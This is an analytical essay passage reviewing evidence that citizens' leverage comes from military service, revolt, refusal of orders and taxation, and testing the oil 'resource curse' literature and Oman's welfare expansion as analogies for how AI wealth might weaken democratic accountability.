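When governments needed mass armies, ordinary people could also bargain with their military service. *Taxing the Rich* (Scheve and Stasavage, 2015) compares top income tax rates in 20 countries between 1800 and 2013. Mobilising for a mass war (defined in their other work as putting at least 2 percent of the population in uniform) was associated with a top rate 15 to 17 percentage points higher, while giving all men the vote was associated with no increase. *Taxation as Compensation*, Hemel's review of the book, reports that the average top rate in countries that mobilised for the First World War rose from 4 percent in 1913 to 63 percent in 1920, compared with a rise from 10 to 17 percent in other countries. *Democracy, War, and Wealth* (Scheve and Stasavage, 2012) had already found the same pattern in inheritance taxes.

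They attribute this to arguments about fairness. When a government conscripts young men, people demand that it conscript wealth too. In April 1917 Canada's finance minister was still rejecting an income tax. The government announced conscription in May and introduced an income tax bill in July. Among arguments about fair taxation in the British parliament, the share that called for taxes to offset some other unfairness rose from under 6 percent before the war to 62 percent during it.

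Hemel suspects that bargaining power mattered more than persuasion. Armies suddenly needed a great many young men, most of whom were not rich, and their families could demand more in return. The speeches don't show which mattered more, because people with a strong bargaining position also talk about fairness. If appeals to fairness were decisive, people who lost their livelihoods to AI might make a similar case for compensation and win, but they would have no equivalent to offer if the outcome depended on bargaining power. Neither explanation easily accounts for why the top American tax rate stayed above 90 percent for more than a decade after the Korean War.

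Mass war didn't always lead governments to tax the rich more. Dorr and Shin (2020), in *War, inequality, and taxation*, studied up to 18 countries and found that it did so only where elites lacked the economic resources to prevent it. Elections may have mattered too. In one of Scheve and Stasavage's two main models, mobilisation raised the top tax rate by about 24 percentage points in countries with competitive elections and by about 1 point in the others. The gap is much smaller in the second model and could be due to chance. If the first model is right, being needed as soldiers helped people mainly where they could also vote.

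Most of the leverage citizens had as soldiers disappeared for reasons unrelated to AI. Railways had made mass armies possible, and precise long-range weapons then made them less useful. The United States ended conscription in 1973, and Americans kept the vote. That counts against the strongest version of premise 1, in which rights lapse soon after rulers stop needing people. But the government still needed Americans as workers and taxpayers, so it had lost only one of several reasons to depend on them.

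### The threat of revolt

In the nineteenth century, European elites gave the vote to poorer people who could then tax them. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, ask why. Fear of revolution is the obvious answer, but a frightened elite could have handed out money and stopped once the danger passed, which would have been cheaper. Acemoglu and Robinson's explanation is that the poor could see this coming. Their model runs as follows:

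1. A rich minority governs. In most years the poor are too disorganised to revolt, but each year there is a probability $q$ that they can, perhaps because of a depression or a lost war.
2. In a year when revolt is possible, the elite can do nothing, pay the poor a transfer or give them the vote.
3. The poor then decide whether to revolt. A revolution destroys part of the economy and gives them the rest.
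4. If they have the vote, they are the majority and can tax the rich every year. If they have only the transfer, it ends when the danger does.

Let $T$ be the largest transfer that taxes can fund in a year, $R$ the yearly gain from a revolution compared with receiving nothing, and $\beta$ the weight people put on next year relative to this one. With the vote, the poor receive $T$ every year. Without it, they receive $T$ this year and can expect it again only in years when they are dangerous. To them this is worth the same as a steady yearly payment of

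$$T\,[1-\beta(1-q)].$$

The elite can buy them off only if this is at least $R$. If it is less than $R$ but $T$ itself is more than $R$, only giving them the vote will prevent a revolution.

Suppose $T$ is $1,000, $R$ is $700 and $\beta$ is 0.9. If the poor can threaten revolt one year in ten, the elite's money is worth $190 a year to them, which is less than $R$, so they will revolt unless they get the vote. If they can threaten revolt eight years in ten, the money is worth $820 a year, which is more than $R$, so they take it and the elite stays in power. A group that can threaten revolt most of the time may therefore end up with a welfare state and no vote, because it can enforce the payments itself.

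Acemoglu and Robinson think this happened in Germany, which had Europe's largest socialist party and a strong labour movement. Bismarck introduced social insurance, while German men voted for a parliament that could not appoint ministers. Britain and France had weaker labour movements and extended the vote. (Acemoglu and Robinson later corrected the formal statement of this result, in *Why did the West Extend the Franchise? A Correction* (2018). The two extremes are clear, but at intermediate values of $q$ people may accept money in one crisis because they expect the vote in the next.)

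The British record fits fairly well. The prime minister, Earl Grey, introduced reform in 1831 after years of riots, telling parliament "I am reforming to preserve, not to overthrow". Riots in Hyde Park in 1866 preceded the reform of 1867, which raised the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.52 million. The threat of revolution could also come from abroad. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* notes that Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands all made democratic reforms after the revolutions of 1848 in France and parts of Germany.

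Grey had reason to exaggerate the danger because he was trying to get a bill past a reluctant parliament, so his words are weaker evidence than they seem. Some historians think the parties were simply competing for new voters. Acemoglu and Robinson reply that the Conservatives lost the next election after passing the 1867 reform, which added far more voters in the towns than in the countryside, where the party was strong.

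Women's suffrage is harder for the theory to explain. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that British women won the vote mostly because attitudes changed, and say this was possible because women's suffrage did not redistribute much from rich to poor. But Hemel points to research finding that progressive economic policies spread as women gained the vote. If that research is right, elites made at least one expensive concession without fearing a revolution.

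Carvalho applies the model to AI, which he expects to make revolt rarer and less dangerous. If revolt becomes impossible, an elite that already rules alone has no reason to concede anything. For Canada or Germany today, the model on its own predicts no change, because it assumes that nobody can take the vote away once people have it. Acemoglu and Robinson justify this assumption by saying that it is hard to exclude people once they have formed parties. Anyone who uses the model to predict the end of democracy has to add the assumption that AI would make excluding them easier. In *A Theory of Political Transitions*, the rich already have a reason to oppose democracy, because the poor vote to tax them more.

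The commitment problem applies to plans for sharing AI wealth. If a government feared unrest during a wave of layoffs and promised everyone a dividend, that promise would be like the elite's transfer in the model. People would have to use their leverage while they had it to get something the government would find hard to take back.

### Refusing orders

Rulers facing a revolt need other people to put it down. Research on nonviolent uprisings against dictatorships suggests that they usually need large crowds, a divided elite and defections from the security forces to succeed. Germany got its first full democracy after such defections. In the winter of 1918–19, army units were in revolt and the economy was collapsing, so the old elite gave way to avoid something worse.

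The same power restrains governments in ordinary times, and Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument beyond soldiers and police. Civil servants and judges have a less visible form of this power because they decide how a law applies in each case.

But soldiers and police often obey. By Mitchell's account, when oil workers in Saudi Arabia held a general strike in 1956, the oil company's security department identified the leaders and the state imprisoned or deported them. Soldiers' independence can also be used against citizens, because an army that can refuse a tyrant's orders can refuse an elected government's too. Mitchell writes that when Syria's parliament held up an agreement for an oil pipeline, the oil companies had the CIA organise a coup, and the colonel who took power suspended parliament and approved the pipeline.

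AI already helps governments deal with unrest. Carvalho cites research by Martin Beraja and colleagues, who found that local governments in China bought more facial-recognition technology after unrest and that the technology reduced further unrest. Those systems still direct human police officers, who might refuse to act. Armed drones that chose and attacked targets themselves would not need those officers.

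A government could gain from automating only part of its army. Suppose it needs 50,000 people to put down an uprising and has $50 million for bonuses. It can offer each person $1,000, and some will have relatives in the crowd. If drones allow 500 people to do the same job, it can pay them $100,000 each and choose only those it trusts.

Automating the civil service would have a similar effect, though the case for it is stronger. Kulveit and colleagues note that AI officials, if a government could control them, would not take bribes, build up their own power bases or object on grounds of conscience. Citizens would welcome an end to bribery. An AI system could in principle refuse an illegal order, but whether it did would depend on who had trained it and who could retrain it. No state has yet replaced most of its soldiers or officials with AI, so all of this is a forecast.

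### Votes and local permission

A vote counts the same whether or not the voter can do anything an employer wants, and British history suggests that votes can get citizens a good deal. According to Acemoglu and Robinson, 40 percent of ten-year-olds were enrolled in school in 1870, three years after the second big extension of the franchise, and 100 percent were in 1900. Employers' need for educated workers may explain part of this increase, but it came before any mass war, and it suggests that voters got schools for their children decades before governments put high taxes on the rich.

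AI companies face this kind of power when they want to build data centres. In a Gallup survey that Holmes cites, 71 percent of Americans opposed a data centre in their area, and 48 percent were strongly opposed. Holmes attributes the opposition to higher power bills, worries about water and how few permanent local jobs the buildings bring.

Few of these people can have any economic power over an AI company. They can influence it because it needs land, water and electricity, and usually permission from local officials they elect. So people can constrain a firm that doesn't need them as workers, even when it is very rich. But a survey measures only opinions, which constrain a company only where officials act on them.

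Even when residents block construction outright, they block it in only one place. A company that loses in one county can look for another, much as an oil company could send a tanker to a different port, and it needs approval in only a few places. A veto also gives residents no share of the profits and no say over what AI companies do elsewhere. Local resistance is not yet evidence of how a government would treat voters it no longer needed, because American governments still rely on people's work and taxes.

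Holmes sees local permission as one of the last forms of leverage left to citizens who don't own the machines. He also says a government could get around it by taking the land through compulsory purchase, passing a federal law that overrides local decisions, or using emergency powers over the electricity grid. If the federal government did any of these over the objections of the towns concerned and lost no support at the next election, that would be much better evidence for the intelligence curse than anything that has happened so far.

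Holmes goes further and argues that every sanction citizens have, including the vote, works only if someone needs what citizens can withhold. Politicians need votes because the law makes them the route to office, and a president who loses an election leaves partly because soldiers and officials would stop obeying one who stayed. A president whose automated forces obeyed no one else could ignore the result. Votes can therefore work even if citizens aren't economically useful, but only if the people or machines that carry out orders respect the count.

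### What an income from AI could replace

Nobody has measured how much of citizens' power comes from each source. As a rough judgment, the part that comes from taxation looks small for people without property. When they won concessions, they had usually threatened to strike or revolt, or the government needed them to fight. In Britain and Germany, money was mostly something they received in return rather than the source of their power.

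Shares in AI would restore some of the power citizens have as taxpayers, since a government that could tax their dividends would have a reason to care about their income. This power would be weak if companies deducted the tax before paying dividends, as employers do now with wages, because citizens could not easily withhold it. An independent income might do more to strengthen their power as voters, if they spent some of it on opposing a government that tried to take it away.

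Sharing AI wealth would not restore workers' power to strike or bring back police officers who might refuse an order. To keep that second safeguard, a country would have to employ human soldiers and officials even where machines were cheaper, and accept that a rival might not do the same. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition between states to push governments to automate, including those that would rather keep people in charge.

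## Does oil wealth make governments less democratic?

Premise 2 is that a government becomes less responsive to its citizens when its revenue does not depend on them. Oil is the best available test, because some governments have relied on oil revenue for decades. Political scientists have argued about the results for 25 years. The best-supported finding is that, since about 1980, dictatorships with a lot of oil have been less likely than other dictatorships to become democracies. The evidence that oil brings down existing democracies is much weaker, so the effect is narrower than the phrase "resource curse" suggests.

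### The first worldwide test

Until 2001, most of the evidence came from case studies of the Middle East. Nearly all the region's oil-rich governments had been authoritarian since independence, so nobody could separate the effect of oil from that of religion, colonial history or anything else these countries had in common. Ross therefore gathered data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997 and scored each one from 0 (complete autocracy) to 10 (complete democracy) using Polity, an index of how countries choose their leaders and limit those leaders' power. He estimated how the score varied with fuel exports as a share of GDP, among countries with similar incomes, similar shares of Muslims in the population and similar scores five years earlier.

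Ross estimated that a country as reliant on oil as Kuwait or Nigeria would score about 1.5 points lower on democracy because of it. Exports of metals and other minerals had a similar effect, but exports of food and other crops had none. This fits the theory of the rentier state, since farming employs a lot of people and produces little rent. The effect also appeared outside the Middle East. But when Ross allowed for the possibility that countries on the Arabian Peninsula were undemocratic for reasons other than oil, his estimate of oil's effect fell by about 60 percent.

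Oil did more harm in poor countries. Suppose a country of 20 million people with an average income of $1,720 finds a field that exports $10 billion of oil a year. That is $500 per person, so average income rises to $2,220 and oil makes up 22.5 percent of the economy. With Ross's coefficients, the change in the country's score after five years is

$$-0.0346 \times 22.5 \;+\; 0.922 \times \ln\!\left(\frac{2220}{1720}\right) \approx -0.78 + 0.24 = -0.54.$$

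The first term is the effect of oil. The second is the effect of income, which is positive because richer countries tend to be more democratic and oil has made this country richer. If average income had started at $8,000, the same field would have lowered the score by only 0.16.

Michael Herb, a specialist on the Gulf monarchies, thinks researchers have given too little weight to the second term, the gain from higher income. A study that holds income constant compares Kuwait with equally rich countries without oil, most of which are industrial democracies, but Kuwait would not be rich without oil. Herb asks how democratic the oil states would be if they had stayed poor, and they might not be very democratic. Blanco, O'Connor and Nugent note in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?* (2016) that Herb also found low democracy scores in Middle Eastern countries without oil, and attributed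 much of this to the influence of neighbouring countries. In the example above, leaving out the gain from higher income would overstate the damage by more than 40 percent.

### Why oil might have this effect

Ross tested three explanations. The first, which he called the rentier effect, includes the taxation and spending effects, along with a "group formation" effect, in which a government uses its money to keep businesses and civic associations from becoming independent enough to demand rights. The second was repression, because oil money can pay for soldiers and police. The third was modernisation. Economic growth usually moves people into skilled jobs and gives them more education, which may lead them to want democracy and enable them to get it. Growth from oil might not bring these changes, because so few people work in the industry.

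He tested each mechanism by adding a measure of it to the statistical model. If oil harms democracy by lowering taxes, for example, then oil's estimated effect should shrink once the model accounts for taxes.

| Mechanism | What Ross measured | Link with democracy | Change in oil's estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxation | Share of revenue from taxes on income, profits, goods and services | Positive | 17% smaller |
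| Spending | Government consumption as a share of GDP | Negative | 7% smaller |
| Group formation | Government's share of the economy | Negative | None |
| Repression | Military budget as a share of national income | Negative, but weak | 6% smaller |
| Repression | Military personnel as a share of the labour force | Negative | 7% larger |
| Modernisation | Jobs, schooling, health, urbanisation and media | Positive for industrial jobs, none for schooling, life expectancy or urbanisation | Too uncertain to judge |

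Taxation explained more of oil's effect than the other explanations did, but only about a sixth of it. When Ross used tax figures from two or three years earlier, the link with democracy disappeared, and he concluded that people respond to a tax rise immediately or not at all. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that taxation slowly builds representative institutions, as it is supposed to have done in England.

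Some of these tests are crude. Government size, for example, is a poor measure of whether a government stifles independent groups, since Sweden has a large government and many such groups. Ross called the results suggestive. They leave most of oil's effect unexplained, which is a problem for people who apply the theory to AI, because their argument needs both the correlation and the mechanism to apply to AI.

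### Comparing each country with itself

Ross could only allow for differences between countries that he could measure. Suppose country A gets 40 percent of its income from oil and scores 20 out of 100 for democracy, while country B has no oil and scores 90. Oil might have caused the 70-point gap, but so might an old and powerful monarchy, or something nobody has thought of. One way around this problem is to compare A with itself over time, checking whether its score falls when its oil income rises. A's geography and colonial past stay the same, so they cannot explain a change in its score. When Ross tried this method, known as "fixed effects", he reported in a footnote that oil no longer had a statistically significant effect.

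In 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo published a study that made this kind of comparison with data going back to 1800. They first looked at 53 countries that relied on natural resources. *The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross, 2014) reports that Haber and Menaldo judged that democracy had tended to decline as resource wealth grew in only eight of these countries. It had tended to increase in 19, and there was no clear pattern in the other 26. In their main statistical model, which covered 163 countries, higher oil income was associated with slightly more democracy. They concluded that there was no resource curse.

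Fixed effects remove some false correlations, but they also make one kind of real effect hard to find. If oil keeps a dictatorship in place for fifty years, the country's democracy score never changes, and a method that relies on changes in the score provides very little evidence of oil's effect there. Wiens, Poast and Clark faced this problem in *The Political Resource Curse* when they classified countries as either democracies or autocracies. With fixed effects, they would have had to drop 83 of their 166 countries, including 58 that had been autocracies for the whole period.

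### What changed around 1980

Andersen and Ross reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data. They objected that tracking only countries with resources leaves no comparison group, like a drug trial in which everyone takes the drug. Oil states became somewhat more democratic after the mid-1970s, but other countries did so much faster. They also pointed out that countries produced little oil for most of the two centuries in the data. Before 1918 no country produced $100 worth per person a year (in 2007 dollars). By 1949 only four did, compared with 49 in 2006.

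Between 1940 and 1980, autocracies above that threshold became democracies at a rate of 1.74 percent a year, almost the same as the 1.67 percent for other autocracies. From 1981 to 2002 the rate was 1.56 percent for the oil producers and 3.70 percent for the rest. These differences look small, but they add up. If the yearly chance of a transition is $p$, the chance of at least one in 22 years is

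$$1-(1-p)^{22},$$

which comes to 56 percent for an autocracy without much oil and 29 percent for an oil producer. For countries that produced more than $500 worth per person, the yearly rate was 0.74 percent, which gives a chance of only 15 percent.

Dictatorships in oil-producing countries fell at almost the same rate as before, while other dictatorships began to fall more often in the wave of democratisation that spread through Latin America, eastern Europe and Africa. So the finding is that oil states largely missed this wave, not that oil made them more autocratic than before.

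Andersen and Ross think the reason was nationalisation. Until the 1970s, a few Western companies known as the Seven Sisters controlled most of the world's oil trade and kept most of the rent. Governments then seized the companies' assets or forced them to accept new terms. Andersen and Ross cite an estimate that governments' share of oil profits rose from 50 percent in the early 1960s to 98 percent by 1974. Rulers also gained national oil companies, through which they could hand out favours in secret.

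The timing fits the nationalisation explanation, but the price of oil also jumped in 1973–74 and again in 1978–79, which would have enriched these governments even if their share of the profits had stayed the same. If nationalisation was the cause, countries that took over their oil earlier should have fallen behind the democratic trend earlier. Andersen and Ross did not test this, because they lacked reliable data and the takeovers often took five or ten years. They acknowledge that they cannot prove their explanation.

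Oil's effect on democracy is also fairly small, and its size depends on the assumed start year. An extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score over the next five years by 1 point out of 100 if the effect began in 1980, or by 4.7 points if it began in 1984. Even with the later date, oil explains only about 3 percent of the variation in democracy over time within oil-producing countries.

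### Missing data

Dictatorships publish fewer statistics than democracies do, and researchers usually leave out any year for which a country's figures are incomplete. Lall's *The Missing Dimension of the Political Resource Curse Debate* shows that these omissions distorted results on both sides of the dispute. Ross's 2001 study overstated oil's harm to democracy because it left out 42 of the 157 countries in his dataset and included too few autocracies without oil. Haber and Menaldo's analysis left out 33 oil-producing autocracies, including every major producer that had never become a democracy, so oil appeared to do no harm.

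Lall filled the gaps in the data using multiple imputation. A computer makes several plausible guesses at each missing number, based on the existing figures. The researcher analyses each completed dataset separately and averages the results, and the more the guesses differ, the wider the margin of error. With the gaps filled, the effect that Ross found in 2001 shrank to about a fifth of its size, and it was no longer statistically significant once Lall allowed for differences between regions. Haber and Menaldo's positive effect also disappeared, but the harmful effect after 1980 grew by more than a third.

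This is probably the best evidence that the change around 1980 was real, but it relies heavily on estimates of missing data. Imputing these figures increased the number of observations in Haber and Menaldo's model from about 10,200 to 17,200. The estimates are good only if the available figures are a reliable guide to the missing ones, which they may not be if rulers hide figures that look bad. Lall accepts that this can happen, but argues that dropping the incomplete cases would nearly always be worse.

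Lall also reran a study by Kristopher Ramsay that used natural disasters to guard against false correlations. An earthquake or hurricane in one part of the world can raise the price of oil, and so the income of a producer elsewhere, without otherwise affecting that producer's politics. Ramsay found that this extra income led to less democracy among 48 oil producers between 1968 and 2002, and the result held when Lall filled in the missing data. Haber and Menaldo doubt the method because the biggest exporters raise production after a shock to steady the price, so a disaster affects producers differently.

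### A result that reversed

Blanco and colleagues, by contrast, found no robust effect of oil on Polity scores, civil liberties or political rights. They studied 61 oil producers from 1974 to 2008 and estimated the long-run relationship separately for each country. They also reran Andersen and Ross's model using only the years after 1980, when oil was supposed to be harming democracy, and oil's effect turned positive.

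This is less damaging than it sounds, because Andersen and Ross's result comes largely from comparing the years before 1980 with the years after. Other countries became much more democratic between the two periods, while oil states changed less. Dropping the earlier years removes this comparison and leaves only a test of whether democracy rose and fell with oil income within the later period. The main analysis by Blanco and colleagues has a similar problem. It includes no countries without oil, and for the Polity scores they had to exclude nine countries whose score never changed in 34 years. These included Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, dictatorships whose lack of change is what the theory predicts.

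The evidence for a curse after 1980 seems to rest mainly on one episode, in which much of the world democratised and many oil states did not, rather than on dozens of separate cases in which a country's oil income rose and its democracy then declined. With only one such episode, it is hard to rule out other explanations for why those oil states did not democratise.

Averaging the studies does not settle the question either. Blanco and colleagues report that Anar Ahmadov combined 29 studies and found that oil had a small negative effect on democracy overall. The effect was larger in the Middle East and North Africa, but in Latin America oil was associated with more democracy. However, according to Lall, 27 of the 29 studies handled missing data mainly by dropping incomplete cases, so the average may contain the same bias as the studies.

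### Is it mostly the Gulf?

Smith and Waldner conclude from regional differences that, if there is a political resource curse at all, it is overwhelmingly confined to the oil monarchies on the Arabian Peninsula. Since the early 1980s, Latin American producers have become democratic, while those in the Middle East have remained autocratic. Most African producers made some progress toward democracy and then stalled, and Southeast Asian producers are split. Mexico and Indonesia, both big producers that had long been authoritarian, became democracies around the end of the twentieth century.

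Smith and Waldner also argue that the small Gulf states distort the statistics through survivorship bias. Without oil, a place like Qatar might never have become or remained independent, and a larger neighbour might have absorbed it. Oil would then help explain why there are so many tiny monarchies to count, which is different from explaining why a given country is not democratic. When Smith and Waldner correct for this, they find no curse. They think oil may even have helped some of the new democracies of recent decades survive. Terry Lynn Karl similarly argued that oil had made possible a democracy in Venezuela that lasted for decades.

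Researchers disagree partly because they measure oil differently. In 1991, fuel exports were worth 45 percent of Nigeria's GDP, more than three times Norway's share in 1995, but Norway had far more oil per person. Nigeria's share was higher partly because the rest of its economy was so small, and poor countries are less often democratic anyway. Andersen and Ross therefore prefer to measure oil income per person. Wiens and colleagues prefer oil's share of the economy, because in the theory of tax bargaining a ruler can ignore taxpayers only if most of his revenue comes from elsewhere. Oil's share is a better guide to how much a ruler needs his taxpayers, while oil income per person shows how much he has to spend on patronage and police.

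Smith and Waldner's argument weakens any claim that oil has the same effect everywhere. It may not refute the resource curse altogether, because Ramsay and Lall found harmful effects in samples that reached well beyond the Gulf. But if a theory works best in the few countries it was invented to explain, there is good reason to be careful about applying it to Canada or Germany.

### Dictatorships that last, and democracies that might fail

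Oil could lower the average democracy score by keeping dictatorships in place, by destroying democracies or both. Wiens and colleagues tried to tell these apart. Between 1816 and 2006, their data contain 121 changes from autocracy to democracy and 72 in the other direction. They let the effect of resources depend on which kind of government a country already had. Let $R$ be income from oil and minerals as a share of GDP. Resources then change the log-odds that a country will be a democracy next year by

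$$-5.13\,R \ \text{ in an autocracy}, \qquad (-5.13+4.88)\,R=-0.25\,R \ \text{ in a democracy}.$$

If resource income doubles from 5 to 10 percent of GDP, an autocracy's odds of becoming a democracy the next year fall by about 23 percent. A democracy's odds of remaining one fall by about 1 percent, which is too little to distinguish from no effect. The effect on autocracies builds up over time. A lasting rise from 5 to 6.25 percent of GDP reduces an autocracy's chance of being a democracy ten years later by nearly a third.

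They explain this by the order of events: Norway, Britain, Canada and the United States had parliaments and courts that could restrain a government before oil money became important. Kevin Tsui's study of oil discoveries is consistent with this. According to Blanco and colleagues, it found that undemocratic countries that made major discoveries ended up about 10 percentage points below the general trend towards democracy, while discoveries made no difference in countries that were already somewhat democratic.

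Oil also seems to protect autocrats from rival autocrats. Joseph Wright, Erica Frantz and Barbara Geddes studied 280 autocratic regimes and, by Lall's account, found that when a country's oil income rose, its regime became less likely to lose power to another dictatorship. This suggests that oil helps whoever is in power stay there, rather than working specifically against democracy.

If so, oil might help elected leaders entrench themselves too. Ross argued this in his 2012 book, *The Oil Curse*. He found that oil made democracies more likely to collapse, because a leader with enough money can buy support while dismantling the rules that restrain him. Lall got the same result after filling in the missing data, though again only for the years after 1980. In Africa, Nathan Jensen and Leonard Wantchekon found that countries that depended on natural resources were more likely to slip back from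 democracy in the mid-1990s, when many of those democracies were only a few years old.

Lall concludes that the danger is confined to democracies with incomes below $5,000 per person, because the effect is statistically significant only there. But his estimates for poorer and richer democracies are almost identical, at 0.12 and 0.13. The estimate for richer democracies is far less certain because they so rarely collapse. The data are therefore compatible with a similar proportional increase in richer democracies' very small risk of collapse, and do not show that these democracies are immune.

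A bigger gap in the evidence is that every country Wiens and colleagues class as highly dependent on resources is an autocracy. Their reassuring result for democracies therefore comes from countries like Norway, where most of the economy is not based on resources. They have no example of a democracy that depends on rents as much as Kuwait does, so they can only extrapolate to such a case.

A democracy can also become less accountable without collapsing, and studies that count only collapses will miss this. Ellis Goldberg, Erik Wibbels and Eric Mvukiyehe looked for this loss of accountability in American states, using data that begin in the late 1920s. Smith and Waldner report that states with more income from oil and coal had lower taxes and less competitive elections for governor, with incumbents getting a larger share of the vote and winning by wider margins. Private companies owned the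 oil and coal, so resource wealth can have some political effects without government ownership.

This is probably the most relevant study in the debate for people worried about rich democracies, but its meaning is uncertain. Governors may have used the money to weaken their opponents, or voters may have liked paying less tax and rewarded the governor for it. In the second case, the elections were working as they should. Either way, these states kept holding elections, and the study shows weaker competition for office, not the breakdown of democracy.

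## Why do some oil-rich governments look after their people?

Some oil-rich dictators neglect their people, but others have built good schools and hospitals, so revenue that doesn't depend on citizens doesn't remove every reason to serve them. The best explanation so far is that the generous dictators feared a revolution. Norway's government, by contrast, is generous because voters could already remove it when the oil money arrived.

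### Oman and Equatorial Guinea

Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea each received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year in natural resource rents. Both had been desperately poor in the 1970s, and a single autocrat ruled each country from that decade onwards. Eibl and Hertog (2023), in *From Rents to Welfare*, compare them to show how differently such rulers can behave. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 deaths per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, when the Middle Eastern average was 32. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell from 263 to 109 over the same period and was still above the sub-Saharan average of 89.

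This comparison has two problems. Infant mortality normally counts only deaths in the first year of life, so using it for Equatorial Guinea probably understates the gap. More importantly, Oman had oil revenue by the late 1960s, while Equatorial Guinea produced little oil before the mid-1990s, so Oman had about 25 more years to spend the money. But Equatorial Guinea could still have done much more by 2010. Basic health care costs a small fraction of $8,000 per person, and Oman went from 3 schools to 68 in three years.

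### Why a ruler might neglect almost everyone

Beblawi and Luciani would have expected Oman's result, which is the spending effect on a national scale, or what political scientists call mass co-optation. *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2008) gives reasons to expect a result closer to Equatorial Guinea's.

In *Leader Survival, Revolutions and the Nature of Government Finance*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith assume that rulers want above all to stay in power, and after that to control as much money as possible. A ruler stays in power by keeping the loyalty of a "winning coalition", the people whose support is essential. These people belong to a larger "selectorate", everyone with a real say in choosing the leader. Where voters elect a president directly, the selectorate is all adults and the winning coalition is half of them. Bueno de Mesquita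 and Smith point out that a quarter can be enough in a parliamentary system like Britain's, because a party needs half the voters in half the districts. A military junta may need only a few officers.

A ruler can reward supporters with private goods, such as cash and contracts, or with public goods that benefit everyone. Suppose he has $100 million, which would pay for clinics worth $300 to each person in the country. If he needs 1,000 supporters, he can give each of them $100,000, which they will prefer to the clinics. If he needs a million, the cash comes to only $100 each, so they will prefer the clinics.

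Small coalitions are also more loyal. Someone who helps a rival take power can't be sure that the rival will keep him on. In the model, his chance of a lasting place in the new coalition is $W/S$, the size of the winning coalition divided by the size of the selectorate. That is 50 percent if the coalition is half the voters, but 0.1 percent if it is 1,000 people out of a million. A dictator's supporters therefore have a lot to lose by defecting, so he can pay them less and keep the rest for himself.

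Oil enters through the ruler's budget:

$$R + N r f(g) \ge pg + Wz.$$

The left side is the ruler's revenue. $R$ is money that doesn't depend on citizens' work, such as oil rents or foreign aid. The rest is tax, paid at rate $r$ by $N$ people who each produce $f(g)$, which rises as the ruler provides more public goods, $g$. The right side is his spending, which is $p$ for each unit of public goods and $z$ for each member of his coalition. Cutting public goods therefore reduces the revenue of a ruler who lives on taxes but barely affects that of one who lives on oil.

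Some public goods, such as a free press and freedom of assembly, also help people organise a revolt. A threatened ruler can either provide more public goods to keep people content or cut these freedoms to stop them from coordinating. In a numerical example with 10,000 citizens, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith find that a ruler who needs fewer than 39 supporters is safe because nobody can organise, and one who needs more than 662 is safe because people are fairly satisfied. Between those numbers, rulers who need fewer than about 494 supporters cut freedoms, and those who need more provide more public goods. Oil tends to make cutting freedoms the better choice for more of these rulers.

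Bueno de Mesquita and Smith tested this on 108 countries between 1972 and 1994, using an index that combined civil liberties, radio ownership, general strikes and whether the government published its tax revenue. Where coalitions were smallest and unrest was growing, additional oil or aid worth 10 percent of GDP was associated with a fall in the index of about a fifth of a standard deviation five years later. They found no such link where coalitions were large. But oil was also associated with less freedom in small-coalition countries where unrest was falling, which the model did not predict, so fear of revolt may not explain the link.

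They add in a note that measures of health don't depend strongly on oil. Their evidence therefore shows that oil dictators restrict freedom, but not that they neglect health care. A ruler can censor the press and still fund clinics, so Oman is less of an exception than it first appears.

### What changed Oman's policy

Like Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, Eibl and Hertog expect oil rulers to keep the money for a small group if nothing stops them. They think rulers share it more widely when an organised mass movement threatens to take over the central government. A ruler without oil may be unable to pay for both soldiers and schools, and is more likely to choose soldiers, but an oil ruler can afford both. Separatists should not have this effect, because better public services won't satisfy a group that wants its own country.

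Oman had oil revenue for several years before its government did much for the population. Sultan Said hated debt and stalled the few health and education projects he had begun. He told British diplomats that they had lost India because "you educated the people". In 1968 he allocated 75 percent of his budget to defence, 1.3 percent to health and 0.8 percent to education.

A rebellion began in Dhofar, in southern Oman, in 1965. By 1968 its leaders were openly Marxist and wanted to take over the whole country. Their main complaint was that Oman stayed poor while it earned oil money and its neighbours grew richer. When a second group attacked the army elsewhere in Oman in 1970, the sultan's son Qaboos deposed his father with British help.

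Within days, Qaboos ordered schools, clinics and water supplies. Public spending rose from 20.6 million rials to 46 million by 1971, and the number of clinics rose from 13 to 29 by 1973. He also kept building up the army. In 1975 he spent more than 500 million rials, 45 percent of it on defence and security, and by 1976 he had defeated the rebels.

British advisers had great influence in Oman, so the welfare programme might have been their idea. Eibl and Hertog checked confidential diplomatic reports and found that Qaboos repeatedly asked for development projects himself. They also found that other Arabian monarchies, including some where Britain had no colonial role, expanded welfare quickly after similar threats. But every oil state in Arabia eventually faced such a movement, so the region has no unthreatened ruler to compare them with.

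### Testing the explanation elsewhere

Eibl and Hertog therefore looked at countries around the world where experts judged that a mass movement seriously threatened the regime. For each one, they used countries without such a movement to estimate how health and schooling would have developed if the threat had never arisen. They chose the estimate so that it tracked the country's real record before the threat, and then measured how far the two diverged over the next 15 years. The results in *From Rents to Welfare* were:

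| Estimated effect of the threat | Oil-rich, movement seeking central power | Oil-rich, separatists | Oil-poor, movement seeking central power | Oil-poor, separatists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secondary school enrolment, percentage points | +15.0 | No clear effect | No clear effect | −5.5 |
| Primary school enrolment, percentage points | +9.7 | −8.9 | −5.9 | +11.5 |
| Equal access to health care, scale of 0 to 4 | +0.25 | No clear effect | No clear effect | No clear effect |
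| Equal access to education, scale of 0 to 4 | +0.22 | +0.36 | −0.09 | −0.12 |

Only oil-rich countries facing a movement that sought central power improved on all four measures. The samples are small, with nine such countries for secondary enrolment and seven for primary. A second method gave similar results except for primary enrolment, where the pattern was unclear.

Two further results matter for applying the theory to AI. The effect appeared with left-wing movements but not with religious or fascist ones, perhaps because only left-wing movements clearly demanded redistribution. The effect also disappeared when Eibl and Hertog replaced oil with other minerals or foreign aid. This may be because those sums were much smaller, but nobody has shown that the pattern holds for windfalls in general.

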